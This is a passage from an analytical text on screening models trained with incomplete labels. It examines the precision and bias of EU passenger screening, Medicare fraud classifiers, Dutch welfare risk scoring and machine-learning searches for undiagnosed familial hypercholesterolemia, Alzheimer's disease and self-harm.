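A second, independent check of each person could have removed many of the errors. The officers said that for suspected junior militants, they often checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check would catch cases where a woman was using the phone, but it could not distinguish a militant from another man, such as his brother. The military said that an independent analyst examined each target,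 which, if accurate, would be a far more useful second stage.

Andersin's 2025 analysis still uses the 37,000 figure and the 10% error rate. To resolve the question, the military would have to disclose the definition its reviewers used, the threshold at the time of the sample, and the number of people marked at that threshold.

### Screening air passengers in the EU

A 2016 EU Directive requires a second stage in passenger screening, in which staff review every automated match before passing it to the police or another authority. Airlines send booking details for flights into and out of the EU to a national office called a passenger information unit. These passenger name records include itineraries, contact details, payment methods and baggage. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with predetermined criteria that describe suspicious travel.

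The criteria resemble a model trained on confirmed cases, although people write and revise them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives examples such as a booking through a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a needlessly long and expensive route, or baggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. In one case, officials wrote criteria after arresting several drug smugglers and then caught a previously unknown passenger with 4 kilograms of heroin, but criteria written this way describe only the smugglers who were caught.

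The Commission's document also reports how many passengers the software flagged and how many remained after staff reviewed the matches:

| Year | Flagged by software | Remaining after human review | Share of flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% | 81% |

In 2019, the software flagged 5,900 of every million passengers, and staff passed on the details of about 1,100 of them. The EU Court of Justice later stated, citing the Commission's document, that "at least five out of six" matches were wrong in both years. That is right for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019, for which the published percentages imply a little over four in five.

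For the remaining fifth, reviewers had decided only that the match was good enough to pass on, which doesn't show that the passengers were criminals. The figures also combine two kinds of error, since a database match is wrong if the passenger merely shares a name with a wanted person, while a criteria match is wrong if an innocent passenger booked an odd route. Staff can often catch the first kind by comparing dates of birth, but a booking record rarely proves that someone isn't a smuggler. Without separate figures, nobody can tell how precise the criteria are, which are the part of the system most like the models in earlier sections.

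Early figures from Austria suggest that the confirmation rate depends heavily on what counts as a confirmed match. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reported that the Austrian unit received 7.6 million records by mid-May 2019 and had about 490 hits a day that needed checking. That makes roughly 37,000 to 50,000 hits, depending on whether the unit started in February or March. These hits represent 0.5% to 0.7% of records, close to the EU's 0.59%. But the unit had only 51 confirmed matches, about one for every 700 to 1,000 hits, and staff intervened in 30 cases. The unit was new and may have had unusual problems, but the gap between one in five and one in 700 is very large, and Austria may have counted only matches that had passed a much stricter test.

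### The 2022 ruling

The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights organization, challenged Belgium's version of the law before the EU's highest court, the CJEU. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld the Directive but interpreted it narrowly. The court accepted that the number of false positives was "fairly substantial" and that the system could also miss people. It did not think this made the screening unsuitable, because the system had already helped to identify some dangerous passengers. It said the system's suitability depended essentially on the human review that follows.

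EDRi disagreed, arguing in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that an error rate of five in six should have been ample evidence that the automated analysis was unsuitable. The court's approach is easier to defend if reviewers remove the errors before anything happens to the passenger. For most wrongly flagged people, the intrusion is then an official looking at their booking, which is far less serious than an arrest. The approach is harder to defend if reviewers tend to trust the software or if passing on a match leads to repeated questioning at airports. A few successful cases can't show that the benefits justify screening everyone, since even a very poor system would catch somebody among millions of passengers.

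The ruling set several conditions that affect how a government could use a statistical model:

- Authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects a passenger on the basis of automated processing alone.
- Units may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert.
- The criteria must be set in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.
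- Unless a country faces a genuine terrorist threat, it may screen flights within the EU only on selected routes or at selected airports where there are specific reasons to do so.

The third condition doesn't clearly prohibit every trained model. A developer could train one on confirmed smugglers, fix its weights, and have officials review it before use. But the court also worried that nobody might be able to explain why an opaque program had produced a match, which would make it hard for a passenger to challenge the result in court. A random forest with 80 features, like the NSA's, would be hard to defend against that objection even if it never changed.

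The fourth condition could improve precision as well as protect privacy. If officials have good reasons for choosing a route, more of its passengers are likely to be cases. On a route where 1% of passengers were cases, the invented model from the first section would have a precision of 49% instead of 16%.

The court also limited the data available for developing criteria. The Commission had defended keeping everyone's records for five years partly because some threats are rare or seasonal and because software needs to learn what normal travel looks like, which is also why a PU method needs an unlabeled pool. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary on the ruling, the court cut the period to six months in ordinary cases. Authorities can keep records longer when there are signs that a passenger poses a risk. A developer who trained on records older than six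 months would therefore have a pool made up mostly of suspicious passengers, without ordinary travel for comparison.

According to the same commentary, countries must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match is valid, and affected passengers must be able to make an informed decision about going to court. Consistent criteria would also make the rejection rates more informative, because a rejected match would mean the same thing in each office.

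*The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* (Kuşkonmaz, 2026) describes national units that continue to screen passengers automatically and develop new criteria, now under the court's narrower reading of the law. Human review regularly shows these units how many flags their staff reject, but not how many dangerous passengers the software missed. They could learn that only by auditing unflagged passengers as well.

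## Fraud detection in health insurance, tax and welfare

Fraud investigators can often get better evidence than intelligence agencies because they can ask for receipts, bank statements or medical records. Some do this for a random sample of claims every year. But many published fraud models are trained only on lists of people who were caught.

### Medicare's exclusion list

Medicare, the US public health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, publishes yearly summaries of what each doctor and supplier bills. The summaries don't record who committed fraud, so researchers match them to the List of Excluded Individuals and Entities, which names people and companies barred from federal health programs. According to HHS OIG's *Background Information & Exclusion Authorities*, the health department's inspector general maintains this list, and the law requires only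 some of the exclusions.

*Impact of the composition of feature extraction and class sampling* (2022) describes the usual labeling rule, which counts all prescribing records from a provider on the list as fraudulent and all other records as non-fraudulent. This is the naive method of PU learning, although these studies usually present it as ordinary supervised learning.

The most detailed of these studies is Johnson and Khoshgoftaar's *Data-Centric AI for Healthcare Fraud Detection* (2023). Each row of their data describes one provider in one year from 2013 to 2019, with at least 80 features, including specialty, number of services, payments and patients' ages. They noticed that the list of excluded providers drops people once they are reinstated, so earlier researchers who used only the current list had labeled some known offenders as honest. By adding archived copies of the list, they raised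 the number of providers labeled fraudulent from 4,355 to 5,046.

They also found a serious flaw in the usual way of testing, which splits the rows at random. A provider can have one row for each year, so some of its rows can land in the training data and others in the test data. A flexible model can then recognize the provider instead of the fraud. On doctors' services, the AUC was about 0.99 with a random split but at most 0.954 when each provider's rows were all in the training data or all in the test data.

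The table shows the results of their better type of model with the corrected test. The last column is the precision that these error rates imply, counting only listed providers as cases:

| Medicare data | Provider-years | Labeled fraudulent | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' services | 8,669,497 | 3,954 | 0.954 | 84.8% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
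| Prescriptions | 5,344,106 | 3,700 | 0.958 | 86.2% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Medical equipment | 2,056,075 | 1,809 | 0.950 | 85.5% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

For doctors' services, the model would flag about 374,000 provider-years, and only about one in 110 would belong to a listed provider. This is partly because Johnson and Khoshgoftaar used a low threshold. They flagged every row whose score exceeded the overall share of fraudulent labels, which is less than 0.05%.

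True precision could be much higher than 0.9%, because some of the unlisted providers are probably committing fraud too. If 1% of provider-years were fraudulent and SCAR held, the same flags would have a precision of about 20%, or 2% if only 0.1% were fraudulent. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar cite an FBI estimate that fraud accounts for up to 10% of Medicare billings, but a developer couldn't use 10% as the share of fraudulent provider-years. A model with 85% recall would then have to flag at least 8.5% of provider-years, and this one flags only 4.3%.

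### What an exclusion shows

An exclusion is good evidence that something went wrong, but not always that the provider committed fraud. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar count seven exclusion rules as signs of fraud. One covers convictions for patient abuse or neglect, and another covers the loss of a medical license, which can happen for reasons unrelated to billing. They also label every claim a provider made before the exclusion ended as fraudulent. If an excluded doctor started overbilling in 2016, their claims from 2013 to 2015 would therefore be labeled fraudulent too.

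The absence of an exclusion is even weaker evidence of whether a provider committed fraud. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, revoked 5,586 providers and suppliers for inappropriate behavior in 2025. That year, according to CMS, law enforcement accepted fewer than 400 of its fraud referrals for potential legal action. Providers who have never been investigated, or whose cases are still open, count as honest in the training data.

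In *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review*, Park and Brociner (2026) chose not to train a supervised classifier on the exclusion list. They work for Falcon Health, a company that sells fraud review, and they concluded that the classifier would predict enforcement decisions instead of provider behavior. Their system describes how each provider's billing has changed and leaves an analyst to find out why. A sudden increase in a procedure could reflect overbilling, a new service or a replaced billing code. They use the exclusion list only afterwards, as a secondary check, because unlisted providers are not verified negatives and listed ones are not necessarily established fraud cases.

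### Newer models and the top of the ranking

Other researchers still use the list. Mozafari, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *CleverCatch*, compared it with 1,635,865 Medicare prescribers and found 2,321 of them (0.14%) on it. They then added 413 expert rules to four existing models. Some rules penalize doctors who prefer an expensive drug to a cheaper one that acts on the same targets in the body, and others penalize heavy opioid prescribing.

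Their results show how poorly the AUC can predict performance among the few providers an agency could investigate:

| Model | AUC | Listed providers found in the top 100 | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.84 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| DevNet | 0.79 | 12.7% | 15.5% |
| PReNet | 0.74 | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| DeepSAD | 0.71 | 18.2% | 21.5% |

DeepSAD had the lowest AUC but found the most listed providers in its top 100, so an agency with time for 100 investigations should choose it. The model with the highest AUC found the fewest. The expert rules raised recall in the top 100 for every model but barely changed the AUC.

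(Mozafari and colleagues define their AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, but this is probably a mistake. Since DeepSAD with rules found more than five times as many listed providers in its top 100 as the ordinary network did, at most 18 of the network's top 100 can have been listed. That is too few for a precision-recall area of 0.84.)

Reported precision can also be misleading. *Pharmacy Fraud in Medicare*, from the anonymous website OpenPrescriber, describes a model that flagged 4,183 of 1,077,354 prescribers and reports 83% precision and 67% recall. According to OpenPrescriber, the developers trained the model on 281 cases from the exclusion list, and 372 excluded providers appear in the prescribing data. Even if the model had flagged all 372, they would make up only 9% of its flags. If both reported figures held for the population, there would be about 5,200 fraudulent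 prescribers, 14 times the number of excluded providers in the data. The reported precision more likely comes from a test set in which fraud was much more common than in the population.

### Ranking hospitals without labels

Another approach keeps enforcement records out of training and uses them only for evaluation. *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025) ranks 2,207 hospitals by how unusual their Medicare billing was. One part of the method looks for unusual combinations of diagnoses and procedures, another compares each hospital with similar ones, and a third looks for spending that patients' medical histories don't explain.

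Shekhar and colleagues then searched thousands of Justice Department press releases about fraud. They found 21 of the 50 highest-ranked hospitals (42%) in the releases, compared with one in 12 hospitals overall. They compare this check to positive-unlabeled data and call the 42% overlap a lower bound, because some of the other 29 hospitals may have committed fraud without getting caught.

That is right if every named hospital is a true case, and it uses incomplete records better than treating the other 29 as errors would. But a hospital could have been named for something other than unusual billing, such as paying for referrals, and in a different year from the billing data. The fivefold improvement over random selection also doesn't show that the method finds fraud five times as often. If large hospitals both bill unusually and attract more investigations, some of the overlap would reflect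 size. Shekhar and colleagues accept that enforcement depends on opportunity and capacity.

### When investigators also clear people

Welfare agencies often have records of people they investigated and cleared, so their models are trained on confirmed negatives and are not PU models. The difficulty is selective labels, since nobody knows what investigators would have found among the people they never investigated.

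Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data. The city had trained it on past investigations (12,707 of them, according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit) labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label included unintentional violations, so someone who forgot to report a change in income could have the same label as someone who hid a job.

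About half of the people in the training data were labeled "yes fraud", but the city found violations in only about 21% of the recipients it investigated at random. The training data had a higher share because they also included people investigated because of tips or as part of a group under study. If the two populations differed only in prevalence, a score of 0.7 calibrated to the training data would correspond to a probability of about 38% among randomly chosen recipients.

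The training data also underrepresented young people. Those under 27 made up 6.9% of recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people instead of about 880). Age was by far the most important feature in the model, and younger people got higher scores, so those higher scores were based on very few examples.

Lighthouse Reports also tested who the model would flag. All else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men, and people who hadn't passed the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be flagged as those who had. The results show that people faced extra scrutiny for things like sex and language, which are not evidence of wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports couldn't check whether the extra flags were wrong because the city withheld the investigation outcomes.

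On average, the city investigated the 1,000 highest-scoring people each year. Some only had to show documents, but investigators searched the homes of others. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city investigated thousands of high-scoring people from 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds. Some of those decisions may have been justified, but Lighthouse Reports found that small errors had led to reduced benefits and large repayment demands.

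The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would raise that share from 21% to about 32%. A thousand investigations would then find about 315 violations instead of 210, and 685 people would go through an investigation that found nothing. Those 315 violations would account for about 5% of all recipients with violations.

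### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that decided which new welfare applications needed investigation. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

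The labels again came only from people selected for investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the applications in the training data were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

The original model's published error rates show why this gap matters. It flagged 35% of Dutch applicants, and 60% of those flags were right. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data were investigation-worthy, and that the model's recall was 44% and its false positive rate 26%. At a prevalence of 7%, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of only 11%.

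The city also ran the model on a year of recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. The city then retrained it, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had been investigation-worthy and more to those who hadn't. This almost eliminated the difference in the test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

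In 2023, the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Its precision probably stayed well above 11%, since somewhat less than half of the city's usual investigations find a problem. This makes sense if ordinary applicants are easier to clear than the people in the training data, all of whom had seemed worth investigating.

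Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for a population in which so few applications warranted investigation, a problem the city could have fixed. But the bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Chance may explain some of this. If the model had wrongly flagged 120 people in a pilot with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% difference would mean 66 women and 54 men, and an unbiased model could easily produce that split.

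The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant. Its caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's analysis had found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city limited the damage by testing the model before relying on it, but applicants wrongly flagged in the pilot were still investigated.

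A council representing welfare recipients objected that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This figure may depend on selective labels. If caseworkers flag 7% of applications and a little under half of those have a problem, they find problems in about 3% of all applications. Without a random sample of the applications they did not flag, nobody knows how many problems they missed.

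### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The Pulitzer Center reports that over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was only one of several ways the tax authority chose parents to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority criticized the model's use of nationality. An investigation didn't have to ruin an honest parent, but officials often demanded a whole year's benefits back over missing paperwork or a small unpaid contribution. A more precise model would have sent fewer honest parents into this process, but it wouldn't have protected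 those it still flagged.

An authority that processes benefit claims has records of both accepted and rejected claims, so there is no good basis for calling this a positive-unlabeled (PU) system. But an accepted claim may be one that nobody examined closely.

### Fraud, error and improper payments

Random audits avoid the selection problem, but agencies use them to measure different things, including fraud, error and improper payments. Fraud requires intent. Error includes honest mistakes by claimants and officials. An improper payment is any payment that broke the rules or lacked the required documents, even if the recipient was entitled to the money.

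Medicare reviewers estimate improper payments by drawing a random sample of claims and requesting the medical records behind them. For the 2024 fiscal year, the estimate for traditional Medicare was about $31.7 billion, or 7.7% of spending. Park and Brociner note that CMS warns against treating such estimates as fraud rates. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on fraud, because a payment to a doctor who treated a patient but lost the notes counts as improper, while a payment to a fraudster with convincing fake notes may not.

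Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid 3.3% of benefit spending in the year to March 2025, with 2.2% due to fraud, 0.7% to claimants' mistakes and 0.4% to the department's own. A developer who used the total as the fraud rate would overstate fraud by half. These percentages are also shares of spending, which can differ from the share of claimants who commit fraud. If 4% of claimants commit fraud and each of them wrongly receives half of an average benefit, fraud accounts for only 2% of spending.

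The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns through its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The projected gap for 2022 was $696 billion, or about 15% of the tax owed, but this includes honest mistakes and late payments. The agency also uses these audits to develop scores that help it choose other returns to audit. Unlike Rotterdam's model, those scores can therefore draw on audits of taxpayers whom nobody had a reason to suspect.

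Estimates that don't come from random samples are much weaker. Mozafari and colleagues cite an industry association's figure that fraud costs about 3% of US health spending, or roughly $300 billion a year. With spending of just over $4 trillion, 3% would be about $120 billion, and $300 billion would be about 7%. A developer who took prevalence from that sentence could be wrong by more than a factor of two, even if one of the two figures is right.

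### PU methods for fraud and money laundering

Researchers continue to develop PU methods for fraud because most offenders are never labeled. *Heterogeneous Multisource Transfer Learning via Model Averaging for Positive-Unlabeled Data* (2025) attributes the missing labels to concealment and the high cost of verification, and proposes combining models from several data sources. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* concentrates training on the few positives that are hardest to distinguish from negatives. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) adds data on connections between people or accounts, which could reveal fraud that looks normal in any one person's records.

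*MINT* (2026) also uses connections, in this case to find illicit accounts in networks of financial transactions. Its largest dataset has 1.8 million accounts, of which 1,004 (0.056%) are known to be illicit. In the other two datasets, the shares are 0.52% and 5.06%. These prevalences are much closer to those in real screening than the prevalences in most PU benchmarks are.

The method needs an assumed share of illicit accounts, π. It treats every unlabeled account as partly illicit, with weight π, and partly legitimate, with weight 1 − π:

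loss = (average loss on known illicit accounts, treated as illicit) + (average over unlabeled accounts of π × loss if illicit + (1 − π) × loss if legitimate)

This differs from Elkan and Noto's weighting, which gives suspicious accounts a higher weight than ordinary ones. Suppose an account's features are r times as common among known illicit accounts as among unlabeled ones. A model that minimized this loss exactly would give the account a score of

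(r + π) / (r + 1)

Setting π to zero gives the naive method with the two groups weighted equally. A higher π raises the scores but doesn't change their order, so in principle a wrong guess about prevalence doesn't affect the ranking, though in practice π may affect how well a neural network trains. The scores are not probabilities. If π is 0.1%, an account with r = 1, which looks no more suspicious than average, gets a score of about 0.5. A bank that froze every account scoring above 0.5 could freeze a large share of its accounts.

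Banks also have selective labels, because they may investigate only accounts that an older system has flagged.

### The case for risk scoring

Agencies have good reasons not to rely entirely on random checks. Investigators' time is limited, and most random checks fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Amsterdam hoped its model would help it investigate fewer people while finding more problems, keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, and save €2.4 million a year. Rotterdam argued that catching a change in someone's circumstances early prevents a large debt later.

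Speed matters to health insurers too, because money is hard to recover once a fraudster has spent it. CMS says it is moving from recovering payments after they are made to stopping them beforehand, and payment suspensions were holding back $5.7 billion at the end of 2025. In late 2025 it also ran a competition, which it says was meant to test whether companies were ready to apply explainable machine learning to Medicare claims. Suspensions can protect public money, but they also make a false positive more expensive for an honest clinic, which still has to pay its staff.

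Yield relative to random selection varied. The hospital ranking was five times as good as random selection at finding hospitals the Justice Department had named, and Rotterdam's model was about one and a half times as good as random selection. Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. A model has less room to improve on random selection when violations are common. Random selection found a violation in 21% of cases in Rotterdam, so even a perfect model could be only 4.8 times as good. In the invented population, the limit would be 500 times.

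An agency can combine random checks with targeted investigations. If Rotterdam had set aside 100 of its 1,000 yearly investigations for random checks, it would have found about ten fewer violations a year, but it would have gained a yearly estimate of prevalence, accurate to within about 8 percentage points, and a set of labels unaffected by earlier suspicion. Rotterdam did run random checks alongside its model until 2021, but it mixed their results with those from tips and themed investigations when it trained the model.

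## Finding undiagnosed disease in health records

When a model flags a patient, a doctor can often order a test that confirms or rules out the disease within days. Surveys may also have measured the disease's prevalence, so developers don't have to guess it. With test results and survey data, outsiders can check a published precision figure much more thoroughly than they could for SKYNET or Lavender.

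Diagnosed patients serve as the confirmed cases, and everyone else is unlabeled.

### FIND FH and inherited high cholesterol

Familial hypercholesterolemia (FH) is an inherited disorder that raises LDL cholesterol from birth and causes early heart disease. Treatment greatly reduces the risk. In *Precision screening for familial hypercholesterolaemia*, Myers, Knowles and colleagues (2019) put its prevalence at one in 250 and estimated that doctors had identified fewer than 10% of Americans who have it. *Integrating New Technologies in Lipidology*, a 2025 review, gives a prevalence of one in 313, which is a small difference for a screening developer.

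Myers and colleagues trained the FIND FH model on 939 patients whom lipid specialists had diagnosed with familial hypercholesterolemia (FH) and 83,136 "presumed controls" without a diagnosis. Everyone had at least one risk factor for heart disease, such as high blood pressure. To estimate the prevalence of FH in this group, the researchers divided the 1.3 million Americans thought to have undiagnosed FH by the 92 million people in a national database who had a risk factor. The result was one in 71, and they discarded controls until the training data matched that ratio. They then used one random forest to select the 75 most useful of over 60,000 features, including cholesterol results and prescriptions, and a second to score patients using those 75.

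This is the naive method, and at that prevalence only about 1% of the controls would be hidden cases. On patients not used in training, the model had a recall of 45%, a precision of 85% and an AUC of 0.89. That precision applies to a group in which one person in 71 has FH. With the same error rates and a prevalence of one in 250, precision would be about 61%.

A related model from Stanford shows a larger gap. *Finding missed cases of familial hypercholesterolemia in health systems using machine learning* reports a precision of 85% on 466 FH patients and 5,000 matched non-cases from another health system, so 8.5% of the people in the test had FH. If one in 250 had it, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20%. The real figure might be higher, since matched non-cases may be harder to distinguish from FH patients than ordinary people are.

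### What happened to the people FIND FH flagged

Four follow-ups checked some of the flagged patients. The Penn figures come from Sheth, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of a Machine-Learning Algorithm in the Electronic Health Record*, except for the number of records, 1,607,606, which comes from Healio's *Machine learning algorithm identifies FH in health care system* (2020).

| Setting | Flagged | Flag rate | Checked | Confirmed | What counted as confirmed |
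|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National database | 1,331,759 | 0.78% | 45 | 87% | Possible, probable or definite FH |
| Oregon health system | 866 | 0.50% | 103 | 77% | Possible, probable or definite FH |
| Penn, review of records | Not given | Not given | 414 | 29% | Probable or definite FH |
| Penn, clinic visits | 5,006 | 0.31% | 153 | 30% | Diagnosed with FH |

The 87% can't be the share of all 1.3 million flagged people who have FH, unless the other published figures are wrong. If it were, the model would have found about 1.16 million cases, or 89% of undiagnosed Americans with FH, but its measured recall was 45%. At that recall, at most 585,000 of the flagged people, or 44%, would have FH. Sampling error isn't enough to explain the difference, because even the bottom of the confidence interval, 73%, would require a recall of about 75%.

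The definition probably explains much of it. Reviewers used three sets of diagnostic criteria and their own judgment, and a patient counted if any of these made FH at least "possible". The people reviewed were also unusual. In the national database, 43 of the 45 had laboratory results, compared with 23% of everyone flagged, and their doctors were FH experts the researchers reached through professional connections. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that neither sample was random.

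Both Penn results used a stricter standard and came out near 30%, which is still useful. If one in 250 patients has FH, a flagged patient who came to the clinic was about 75 times as likely to have it as an average person. The model also improves on a simple cholesterol cut-off, which would have found only about half of the patients confirmed in the first two checks.

### When people don't take the test

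Penn's clinic saw 153 (3%) of the 5,006 people flagged. The researchers first asked each patient's primary care doctor for permission, and 57% of the flagged patients were dropped because the doctor refused or didn't reply. Patients who declined gave reasons such as the long drive, the cost of the visit or parking, and never having heard of familial hypercholesterolemia (FH). Of the 153 patients seen, 112 took a free genetic test.

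The program diagnosed 46 people. If 30% of all those flagged have FH, there were about 1,500 cases to find. But that rate may not hold for the people who didn't come to the clinic. Nearly half of those who came had a parent, sibling or child with early heart disease, which could have made them both more willing to come and more likely to have FH. Without an assumption about the 4,853 people the clinic never saw, precision could be anywhere between 1% and 98%. Some of the 46 may already have been diagnosed, because the model flagged several patients whose FH was known but missing from the diagnosis codes. Sheth and colleagues also didn't examine a comparison group of unflagged patients, so they couldn't measure how many cases the model missed.

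To improve the response, doctors at Dartmouth Health, a rural health system, reviewed the flagged records, wrote to suitable patients and then phoned them up to three times (Forcino, Sturke and colleagues, 2025, *A novel outreach approach for identification of familial hypercholesterolemia*). Many patients set the letter aside but responded to a call. One, who had seen heart disease in the family, had put the letter away, "afraid to face reality". The doctors thought the calls worked but took too much time to continue. The project identified 61 undiagnosed people who were likely to have FH, according to Vitals Magazine's *Patient Impact* (2025).

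### Who gets diagnosed in the first place

FH is present from birth, and treatment works best when it starts early. Yet the people FIND FH flagged in the national database had an average age of 61. Myers and colleagues attribute this partly to training cases from specialist clinics, which usually see patients late, and partly to the lack of cholesterol results for people under 40. SCAR fails here because the model learned to find the kind of patient doctors already diagnose, and it is most likely to miss the people who would gain most from a diagnosis. Dartmouth's review of records could not fix this, because it excluded patients with no recorded LDL level.

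Testing the relatives of diagnosed patients avoids some of the problem. Familial hypercholesterolemia (FH) is a dominant genetic condition, so a patient's sibling or child has about a 50% chance of having it, whatever their age or medical history. At that prevalence, even a mediocre test has high precision. A Dutch national program found more than 28,000 people with FH between 1994 and 2014, largely by testing families.

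Access to diagnosis also differs between ethnic groups. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, used the records of 97,403 older patients at UCLA Health, of whom 4,250 had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. They compared the share diagnosed in each group with prevalence estimates from studies that assessed people directly. If those estimates hold for UCLA's patients, doctors had diagnosed 43% of cases among white patients but 31% among African American and Latino patients.

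These separate prevalences are what the developer lacked in the earlier example of groups A and B. Tran and colleagues used those figures in training:

1. Train a first model to separate diagnosed from undiagnosed patients. Anyone who scores lower than every diagnosed patient becomes a reliable negative.
2. Within each ethnic group, label the highest-scoring undiagnosed patients as positive until the group's share of positives matches its survey prevalence. Label some low-scoring patients as negative.
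3. Train a final model on all of these labels.
4. Choose a separate cut-off for each group, so that the share of patients diagnosed or flagged matches the share who are diagnosed or have other evidence of the disease.

The evidence in step 4 is other diagnosis codes and medicines that suggest Alzheimer's disease. By these proxies, the model found 77% to 81% of the undiagnosed cases in every group, while an ordinary classifier that treated undiagnosed patients as negatives found 39% to 52%.

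### Checking the correction without knowing who is ill

The proxies and the surveys disagree about how many cases there are. In this table, the highest possible precision is the share of new flags that could be right if the survey estimate were correct for UCLA's patients:

| Group | Diagnosed | Survey prevalence | Diagnosed or flagged | Highest possible precision | Precision judged by proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
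| White | 4.3% | 10% | 18.7% | 40% | 80% |
| African American | 5.8% | 18.6% | 22% | 79% | 79% |
| Latino | 4.3% | 14% | 18.5% | 68% | 77% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 19.3% | 23% | 77% |

Based on the survey, up to 3.5% of East Asian patients could have undiagnosed disease, but the model newly flagged 15.4%. Dementia may be more common among UCLA's patients than in the community. The proxies may also be too broad. The most important feature in the final model was a general code for dementia and the second was memory loss, so doctors had already noticed a problem in many of these patients. Four of the top 20 features also overlapped with the proxy codes, so the check partly tested the model on information it had already been given.

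Genetic data are a more independent check, because a missed diagnosis doesn't change a patient's DNA. Tran and colleagues calculated polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many gene variants, for a separate set of patients. The average score was 1.01 for diagnosed patients, 0.59 for those the model flagged and 0.41 for those it didn't. The flagged group therefore seems to contain undiagnosed cases. But if undiagnosed cases had the same average score as diagnosed ones, and no unflagged patients were cases, only about 30% of the flagged patients would be cases. This estimate is rough because average scores differ between ethnic groups and undiagnosed cases may have a lower genetic risk.

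The genetic check was weakest for the groups with the most missed diagnoses. Among African American patients, those flagged had slightly lower genetic risk scores than those not flagged. Tran and colleagues suggest that this is partly because researchers derived the scores from people of European descent. A second check counted copies of APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. It gave the expected result for African American patients but not for Latino ones. These two failures leave less evidence that the correction worked for the people it was meant to help, though they don't show that the correction was wrong.

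### Cases that doctors wrote down but didn't code

Some cases appear in a doctor's notes but not in the patient's diagnosis codes. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, looked for such cases of self-harm in the records of 1,329,120 American veterans, of whom only 1.85% had a code for it. They used PULSNAR, Kumar and Lambert's method for biased labels, which sorted the confirmed cases into 14 types and estimated that 10.46% of the veterans had harmed themselves at some point. The version that assumes SCAR gave an estimate of 3.47%.

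Reviewers then read the notes of 97 veterans who had no code for the condition, one from each 1% interval of predicted probability between 1% and 97%. The model predicted about 48 cases, and the reviewers found 39. Kumar and colleagues lowered every probability by the same amount on a log-odds scale so that the predictions matched the reviewers' count, which reduced the overall estimate to 7.91%. By this estimate, only 23% of documented cases have a code.

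The estimate depends on the model's error being similar at every level of risk, and the chart reviews cast doubt on that. All four reviewers found self-harm in 3 of the 24 charts with a predicted probability below 25%, and in only 4 of the 23 above 75%. Well-calibrated probabilities should separate the two groups much better. Most veterans have low probabilities, so a small error there would change the total considerably, and only 24 charts were available to detect it.

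Reviewers had to judge these cases from charts because no blood test can confirm self-harm. They disagreed about whether punching a wall counts, and in 11 of the 39 positive charts at least one reviewer missed the evidence. Even careful reviewers would count a veteran who never told a doctor about self-harm as a non-case.

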